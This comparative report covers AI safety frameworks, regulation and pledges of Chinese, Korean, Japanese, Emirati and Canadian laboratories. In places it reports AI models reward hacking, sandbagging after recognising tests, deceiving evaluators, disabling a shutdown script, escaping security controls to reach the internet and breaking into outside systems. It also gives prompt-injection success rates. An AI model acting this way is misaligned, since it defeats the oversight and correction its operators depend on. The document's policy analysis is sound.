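# Safety practices and research norms of AI laboratories outside the United States and Europe

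## The laboratories and the safety practices being compared

AI laboratories are the companies and research institutes that train large general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Their safety practices are the steps they take to keep those models from causing serious harm, such as testing for dangerous abilities, building in protections, deciding whether a model is fit to release, and telling outsiders what they found. Most published accounts of these practices concern OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies in the United States and Europe. Laboratories in China, South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada also train capable models, and some have signed the same international commitments as the American companies.

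They range from start-ups to state institutes. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

| Country | Laboratory | Type | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek | Start-up | Open-weight language and reasoning models |
| China | Moonshot AI | Start-up | The Kimi models, mostly open-weight |
| China | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Start-up | The GLM models, mostly open-weight |
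| China | MiniMax | Start-up | Language, speech and video models |
| China | Alibaba | Internet company | The Qwen models, many of them open-weight |
| China | Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed institute | The Intern research models, and safety tests |
| South Korea | Naver | Internet company | HyperCLOVA X, strongest in Korean |
| South Korea | Samsung Electronics | Conglomerate | The Gauss models, for its own devices and staff |
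| Japan | NTT, NEC, Fujitsu | Telecoms and electronics groups | Japanese-language models for business customers |
| Japan | Preferred Networks | Start-up | The PLaMo Japanese-language models |
| UAE | G42 | State-linked technology group | Arabic-English models and data centres |
| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | State-backed institute | The open-weight Falcon models |
| Canada | Cohere | Start-up | Language models for businesses |

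Large technology companies back some of the Chinese laboratories that are called start-ups. The Hindu lists Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi as backers of Zhipu, and MLex (2025) names Alibaba and Tencent as backers of MiniMax. Alibaba has therefore invested in at least two laboratories that compete with its own.

### Six parts of safety practice

"Safety practice" is too vague to compare across a dozen organisations, but six parts of it leave traces that an outsider can look for.

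The most visible practice is the safety framework, a document in which a developer names severe risks, sets thresholds of capability or risk, and promises added protection, a delay or a halt when a model reaches one. G42 tracks biological weapons and cyberattacks in its framework, and one of its biological thresholds is a model that could help someone with only introductory biology develop a weapon. That example comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American evaluation non-profit. METR counted twelve such frameworks, three of them from Naver, G42 and Cohere. It found capability thresholds in only nine, and Naver's and Cohere's were among the three without them.

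Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices with biological tasks, how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how well it answered a public set of biology questions. Trials with human novices are rare. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found that none had run such a trial on its current flagship model. The tests are also becoming less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

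External testing means evaluation by someone other than the developer. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, though it developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it grades. Testing before release depends much more on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing finished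 only after a period of broad internal use.

Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help: refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Gray Swan found that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

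Disclosure covers what a laboratory publishes about its models, tests and accidents, and when. Google reported in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test the previous May. Google disclosed this after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

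Internal governance is the hardest part to see from outside. The main questions are who can stop a release and whether employees who raise concerns keep their jobs. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can overrule it. Of the nine companies in the index, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. Having a policy doesn't guarantee protection. Reviewers rated Meta's policy reasonably well but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

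### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, combine several of these parts. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first sixteen signatories. Six are from countries in the table above: Zhipu, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, TII and Cohere. None of the sixteen is Japanese. Britain added more Chinese companies in February 2025, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, as signatories.

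The central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The full text, which survives in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is fairly specific about what belongs in one. A signatory undertakes to:

- assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are;
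- describe the protections that will keep risk below those thresholds, and the steps it will take if a model reaches one;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
- assign responsibility and resources inside the company;
- publish how it is carrying all this out, and explain what part outsiders play, if any.

Signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased weights from theft, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The text does not mention whistleblowers.

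These promises leave companies a lot of discretion. Each company picks its own thresholds, may withhold information that is commercially sensitive enough, and may change its approach as long as it publishes the reasons. Nobody inspects the companies, and there is no penalty for breaking a promise. The definition of "frontier AI" covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a laboratory whose models trail the leaders could argue that the promises it signed do not yet bind it.

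### The American and European yardstick in 2026

It would be convenient to measure everyone else against "Western practice", but in 2026 that standard is both uneven and moving.

The promise to halt development has changed more than any other part of the frameworks. In December 2025, METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the following summer, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that all four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust requirements if a rival behaves differently. All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for what competitors do. The clause about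 evolving approaches might be read to allow one, but that reading is strained.

Later in the year, the companies went further than their written policies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed in an essay that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and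 undesirable". Executives made these decisions and can reverse them, and an outsider could not have predicted them from the published thresholds.

Long documents did not prevent accidents either. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, in several cases during safety testing.

Some safety practices that used to be voluntary are now law or close to it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers. These rules set a rough minimum standard for American and European practice, at least on paper.

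Mistral, the leading European laboratory, is based in France and signed the Seoul commitments, but it has no published safety framework. It came last of the nine companies in the index, below DeepSeek. The three failing grades went to one American company (xAI), one Chinese (DeepSeek) and one European (Mistral). The grades are judgements, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Whether a company has published a framework, however, does not depend on the reviewers' views, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published one either.

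### Open weights

Mistral responded to its grade by saying that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need. The strength of that reply depends on what happens to safeguards when a developer releases a model openly.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter every request and answer, ban an account, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, users can run their own copies without the developer's filters and account checks. The model's trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights, but a user can fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of complying with harmful requests until it stops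 refusing. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the old one.

METR found measures against the theft of weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks it examined, but these measures serve no purpose once a developer has openly released its weights. Safety then depends almost entirely on testing before release. Because someone will remove the model's refusals, those tests would have to cover the model without them.

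Even without tampering, open models tend to do worse. One of Gray Swan's benchmarks tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Nvidia is American, so this is a problem with open models generally, and open models are common in China.

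Mistral has a point about scrutiny, since anyone can test a published model without its maker's permission. That is a large part of why outsiders know as much as they do about Chinese models.

### Anquan

In Chinese documents, the word translated as "safety" in "AI safety" is *anquan* (安全), which also means "security". In English-language writing on AI, "safety" usually refers to accidents, misuse and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. *Anquan* can include all of these, but in Chinese regulation it also covers public order and control of what people read.

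In March 2025 China's internet regulator released a standard listing 31 "main safety and security risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models gave boilerplate about government policy and named no programmes, while Alibaba's named some and added praise for official initiatives. Going by sample test questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped to write, the boilerplate is closer to a pass than a fail, though an English-speaking reader would probably call it a failure to answer.

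So a Chinese laboratory that reports passing an *anquan* assessment may have shown nothing about biological weapons. But *anquan* can cover more than censorship. Colville grants that some of the 31 risks match international standards, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that a pledge by Chinese companies closely resembles the Seoul text, with promises to red-team for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. Readers therefore need to check which risks a given document lists.

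### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence about these laboratories varies widely in quality. A reasonable ranking of evidence for what a laboratory does, as opposed to what it intends, puts independent tests first, followed by law, company documents, survey answers and interviews.

An independent test shows how a particular model behaved, regardless of what its developer claims, but not how the developer decided to release it or what the developer knew at the time. Independent tests also usually exclude models that the developer has not released.

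Law shows the minimum that a developer must do and who can punish it for falling short, but not whether the developer complies. It also helps readers interpret a lack of published safety information. In China, a provider must file a model with the regulator before launch, so some safety material may exist that the public never sees. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law because the American practice of voluntary publication is a poor baseline for companies that report to a regulator.

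Company documents record exact wording, which let reviewers notice that the pause pledges had weakened. Their descriptions of company practices are claims that the index treats as truthful because it has no way to check them. These claims are more credible when they embarrass the company, as when Alibaba disclosed its models' tendencies to misbehave. Missing documents are ambiguous. The records on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral were blank, and some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

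Survey answers include information that companies would not otherwise publish, such as details of Google DeepMind's and Meta's whistleblowing arrangements. However, the answers are unverified, and companies choose whether to reply. Five of the nine companies replied, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them, so the survey answers cannot show whether other Chinese companies follow the same practices.

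Interviews and public statements come last. They show what a leader wants people to believe, and occasionally what the company will do next. At the Seoul summit, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said it was "imperative" to prioritise "robust safety measures", but two years later the company had still not published a safety framework.

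## Chinese law: tests and filings before a model is released

Before a Chinese laboratory opens a chatbot to the public in China, it must complete a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Both requirements come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The laboratory does not have to publish a safety framework.

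### Who files, and what follows

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank's internal assistant and a service that a Chinese laboratory sells only abroad are therefore both exempt.

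Within that scope, Article 17 requires an assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. The provider of a general chatbot would struggle to argue that the phrase doesn't apply, because the chatbot can write a political essay for anyone who asks. The provider of a tool that only removes the background from photographs might be able to make that argument.

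The provider carries out the security assessment, then files its algorithm. Article 17 does not specify the paperwork or a deadline, but refers providers to separate state rules on security assessments and algorithm filing. A provider must also amend its filing when the details change.

The regulator also does its own checks. Colville's *_China_Chatbot_26* relays an account by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which CAC staff repeatedly question a new model about the most sensitive political topics of the day. The account is second-hand and does not include the number of questions or the pass mark, so it is hard to say how many models fail at this stage. The Measures also let regulators inspect a provider, which must then explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential, and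 the Measures do not require anyone to publish the results.

After launch, the provider is legally responsible, as the producer, for what its model generates. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating that content, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds users doing something illegal with the service, it must warn, restrict or cut off those users, keep the records, and report that too. It must also label generated images and video, run a complaints channel, and take steps to stop children from becoming addicted.

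The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 directs regulators to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. Violations can also lead to police penalties or criminal prosecution. Suspension is probably the threat that matters most to a start-up whose main product is one chatbot.

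### The test

The Measures require an assessment but do not describe it. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, did so in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, treats that document as the criteria for the Article 17 assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, builds on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025.

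Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI were among the organisations that drafted the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some companies are tested against a standard they helped write. The code GB/T means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, and its list of risks and its test methods appear in appendices "for reference". But the introduction lists filing as one of the standard's uses, so a provider that ignored it would probably have to explain why.

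The list has 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types | Examples | Minimum test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
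| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, endangering someone's health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The provider writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000, covering every language and type of output the service offers, and must update them at least monthly. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the provider decides how to divide the other 870.

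For example, a company with a bank of exactly 2,000 questions draws 1,000 at random, puts them to the model and has people read the answers. At least 900 answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company then draws another random sample of at least 1,000 questions from the same bank and checks the answers with software, such as keyword lists and classifiers. The pass mark is again 90%. Both tests apply to the model's output before any filter on the finished product changes it.

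A model could score 100% by refusing every question, so the company also measures refusals. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing every question about China. The company samples 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second.

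The pass marks apply to all the risks together, so a model can pass despite failing every question about one of them. Suppose a model fails every question about promoting terrorism and handles everything else perfectly. With the minimum of 50 questions, terrorism makes up 2.5% of the question bank, so the model would fail about 25 of the 1,000 sampled questions and pass with roughly 97.5%. It would probably pass the refusal test too, where the minimum is 20 questions per risk out of 500, or 4%, and up to 5% of answers can fail. All failures count equally, whether the model produces a call to terrorism or an ageist joke. A company would be unwise to rely on this leeway for political questions, given what CAC staff reportedly ask.

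The Standardization Administration of China also sets limits on training data. A provider must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and must find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data and must find at least 98% of it acceptable. The provider must repeat the safety assessment after an important model update.

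It is unclear how strictly the regulator enforces these requirements. In a note on their English version, the standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the more stringent measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

### What the test leaves out

The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company could include a test question about growing a pathogen under terrorism, harm to health or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require one.

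Adding such questions would help only a little, because the test checks whether answers contain forbidden content, not what the model can do. A model that declines every question in the bank would pass, even if it could design a weapon once a user removed its refusals. The test also scores only answers, so it does not show how a model behaves when it has tools and a long task.

The standard requires providers to protect the model from attackers. They must look for backdoors in the model and vulnerabilities in their code, and monitor for attacks such as prompt injection. These measures do not test whether the model could help someone attack a hospital or a power grid.

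### Models released only as weights

The Interim Measures do not mention publishing weights. On the most natural reading, a laboratory that uploads a model's weights but runs no service for the Chinese public has nothing to file, because the Measures exempt developing the technology without providing a service. A company that builds a public chatbot on those weights becomes a provider and must file. The argument that the laboratory must file too relies on the definition of providers, which includes those who offer services "through programmable interfaces and other means". A regulator could argue that "other means" covers publishing weights, but putting a file on a download site hardly counts as providing a service.

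Two law scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, also see a gap here. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, they found that China lacks adequate mechanisms for assessing the risks of open-source models and tracking their spread. They proposed a permanent centre to assess these risks, with stricter treatment for highly capable models, which suggests that the filing regime does not already cover the problem.

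The gap is narrower in practice because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others run public chatbots in China as well as publishing weights. They have to assess those chatbots, and the trained behaviour they test is also present in the published weights. That behaviour is not very reliable, though. Colville asked DeepSeek-R1-0528 his question about Uyghur exchange programmes five times, outside DeepSeek's own app. Three answers repeated the official line. The other two were fairly neutral, and the model recommended the World Uyghur Congress, an outspoken critic of the Chinese government.

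### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has written about severe risks in a separate series of documents. It released the first on 9 September 2024, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces the committee's English text. The committee has published a new version every September since.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, summarised the changes between versions in an interview (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Version 1.0 concentrated on flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. Version 2.0, from September 2025, paid more attention to wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics, and added principles for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found in this version growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss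 of control. Version 3.0 turned to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

Chinese officials' concerns about AI extend beyond censorship. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse after recognising a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also describes agents that launch cyberattacks unprompted while pursuing a legitimate task, and AI that lets unskilled attackers run complex operations. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans may become unable to predict or control its speed and direction.

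The committee objects that the makers of closed models set safety rules that outsiders can hardly audit. It also raises the familiar objections to open models, that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can withdraw copies already released.

This document still uses *anquan* broadly. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary, finds that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate and adds ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. TC260 also lists other countries' export controls among the security risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, though China proposed its own export controls on AI a month later.

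According to the commentary, operators should also give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it. The document sorts risks into five grades and outlines a regulatory sandbox where companies can try out new systems under supervision.

No version of the framework is legally binding on laboratories. The interview with Wen describes version 3.0 as guidance rather than mandatory law, and Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. That may give it some force, since companies in China depend on the regulator's goodwill.

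The warnings will not bind anyone until they become rules or mandatory standards, and some are starting to. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy on agents in May 2026. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the first of its kind, according to Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has added loss of control and dangerous misuse to its own benchmark. The 31-risk test, which dates from April 2025, before versions 2.0 and 3.0, still includes none of these risks.

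### Export controls and open weights

In August 2026, China had no rule against publishing the weights of a powerful model. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop such releases whenever it liked and had judged the risk acceptable so far. He thought a cyber or biological incident might change that judgment, but he did not expect fear of dissidents to do so, because the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. He also suggested that because Chinese laboratories trail American ones by about six months, Chinese officials can anticipate problems and step in before the next release.

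Two months later the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts 23 AI technologies among them, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would require licensing. Consultation closed on 15 November, and the firm still described the list as a draft two days later.

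A model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if any one of three conditions holds:

- the developer used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model meets a test of global leadership, which Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, gives as a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

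Training on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, would separately require a licence, with some exceptions. Training on "core data", a more sensitive category, would lead to a ban. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines important data and two trillion parameters into a single condition. The law firm goes through the draft item by item and treats them separately, so its reading is safer to rely on. On that reading, size alone would bring Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which the newspaper gives as examples of models that large, under the controls.

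Under the draft, technology already public through open release or academic papers would fall outside the controls, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would let exports go ahead more or less as soon as the exporter reports them. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or a programming interface without a licence because the weights would stay in China, but delivering the weights to a customer abroad would count as an export.

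An automatic licence involves no safety test, so it would not stop a laboratory from publishing a dangerous model. But the government would learn of each restricted model before it left the country, and officials could later stop granting the licence automatically. They could then slow or block releases, which Webster expected them to want to do if the risks grew.

One part of the system already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before sending any of the 40 listed technologies abroad, even if the export had already begun. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and interprets it as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license. The law firm gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of what exporters must register. Posting weights under an open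 licence probably counts, because the licence permits foreigners to use them, but the registration rules leave this unclear.

The proposed export bans address severe risk more directly than anything in the filing regime. They include AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the ministry cites the danger of attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems. The bans would apply only to exports and would not limit what a laboratory may build or deploy within China. It is also unclear whether they would cover a general model that can write good malware but wasn't designed to, because the law firm treats a technology's intended use as an important factor in classifying it.

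### Stricter about what?

Mandatory testing makes Chinese practice stricter about the content of model output. A provider has to test its model with questions about subversion, separatism and the national image, and the results must meet a threshold set by the standard. The state can suspend the service afterwards. American companies face no comparable test of political content before release, and most American readers would object if they did. China also requires detailed checks on discrimination, privacy and training data, which are harder to dismiss as censorship.

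The Chinese filing rules, however, cover fewer severe risks than OpenAI's and Meta's own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers a similar list without manipulation. A Chinese company can complete its filing without testing for any of these risks except perhaps manipulation, which overlaps slightly with the content rules on false information.

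The American documents are weak in a different way because their thresholds are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable criteria, and on loss of control they mostly offered research plans. Even under California's Senate Bill 53, the developer writes the framework it must follow.

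Chinese providers must meet a precise standard for offensive or illegal answers, whereas American providers must keep their own vague promises about catastrophes. Those promises are more useful to someone worried about engineered pathogens, provided the company keeps them. China's mandatory standard for agents could change this if its drafters include pass marks for tests of loss of control. Chinese laboratories would then face a state requirement on a risk for which American companies still set their own limits.

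## The voluntary safety pledge of Chinese companies

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed six voluntary safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, organised the pledge. CAICT, the ministry's research institute, runs the alliance's secretariat and later tested some of the signatories' models.

Most of the big Chinese developers signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI and a subsidiary of ByteDance, the developer of TikTok. The start-ups Moonshot AI and Baichuan did not, although the heads of both had spoken about AI's risks at a conference in June 2024. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). Baichuan's head compared artificial general intelligence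 to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction.

Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers of the Seoul commitments, an international pledge, approached several Chinese companies before the May 2024 summit, but only Zhipu signed. MLex reported that MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025, so three companies have now signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge.

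A voluntary pledge to this alliance may shape later regulation. Singer points out that the alliance's working groups wrote recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A new pledge could also fill a gap in current regulation. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government.

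### The six commitments

Under the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company promises to:

1. name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team, define "realistic" risk baselines, take "appropriate" measures when it releases models openly, and manage risk throughout a model's life;
2. have experts red-team its models before each release or update, and test large models above all for understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and for how they perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law;
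3. protect training data from poisoning (tampering meant to corrupt the model), encrypt operational data, and stop models from leaking business secrets or private information;
4. monitor its software and hardware, run regular simulated break-ins, and keep a plan for responding to security incidents;
5. disclose its safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, what it is for, and what its limits and risks are;
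6. do research on frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings openly.

The third and fourth commitments cover ordinary information security, and a bank could sign them with little change to its practices. The second is the most demanding because it applies to updates as well as new models. However, it lets each company decide what counts as a bad result, and the priority areas resemble a list of customers more than dangers.

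### The pledge beside the Seoul commitments

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before release or update, with no severe threats named |
| Safety teams | Assign responsibility and resources | Named leader and specialised team |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; report capabilities and limits | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
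| Thresholds | Set the level at which a severe risk is intolerable | "Realistic" risk baselines, undefined |
| Halting development | Promised in the extreme case | No counterpart |
| Role of outside testers | Explain it, if there is one | No counterpart |
| Theft of model weights | Protect unreleased weights | General infrastructure security only |
| Open release | No counterpart | "Appropriate" measures |
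| Data poisoning | No counterpart | Detect it and deal with it |
| Deadline | February 2025, for the framework | None |

The Chinese pledge and the Seoul text are most alike on safety teams and on telling the public about a model's abilities. They differ more on red-teaming than Singer suggests. He says both commit companies to looking for severe threats, but only the Seoul text does.

The risk baselines are the closest thing to a threshold in the Chinese pledge. The Chinese wording means roughly "baselines that fit actual needs", which could describe either a minimum standard of protection or a level of danger that a model must not reach. The signatories don't say what they will do if a model fails to meet that standard or reaches that level.

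Suppose a company's red team finds that a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. A Seoul signatory should already have decided what level of that risk is intolerable, and it has promised not to develop or deploy the model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google just promised to halt AI development*. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge has met its commitment to test, but must still tell the public about the risk, perhaps in the model's documentation. It can then publish the weights with whatever measures it considers appropriate.

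Singer acknowledges that red lines are central to the Seoul text and missing from the Chinese one. He suggests that Chinese officials may have found them too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to look welcoming to AI after its crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence. The gap has since narrowed in practice because the leading American signatories have weakened their own promises to pause.

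### The 2025 version

A revised pledge came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the launch, and the head of CAICT led it. CnAISDA is a coalition of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) kept the substance of the first five commitments. It expanded the sixth to include a promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. A new seventh commitment covers international exchanges on safety, public education, and narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI.

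Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) finds slightly more emphasis on frontier safety in the new text, but notes that it leaves the frontier risks undefined and no longer mentions agents and robots. The revision also removed the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the 2024 pledge came to addressing loss of control. The new text is therefore somewhat stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control, the other main category of severe risk. At the same event, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the pledge he launched mentions none of these.

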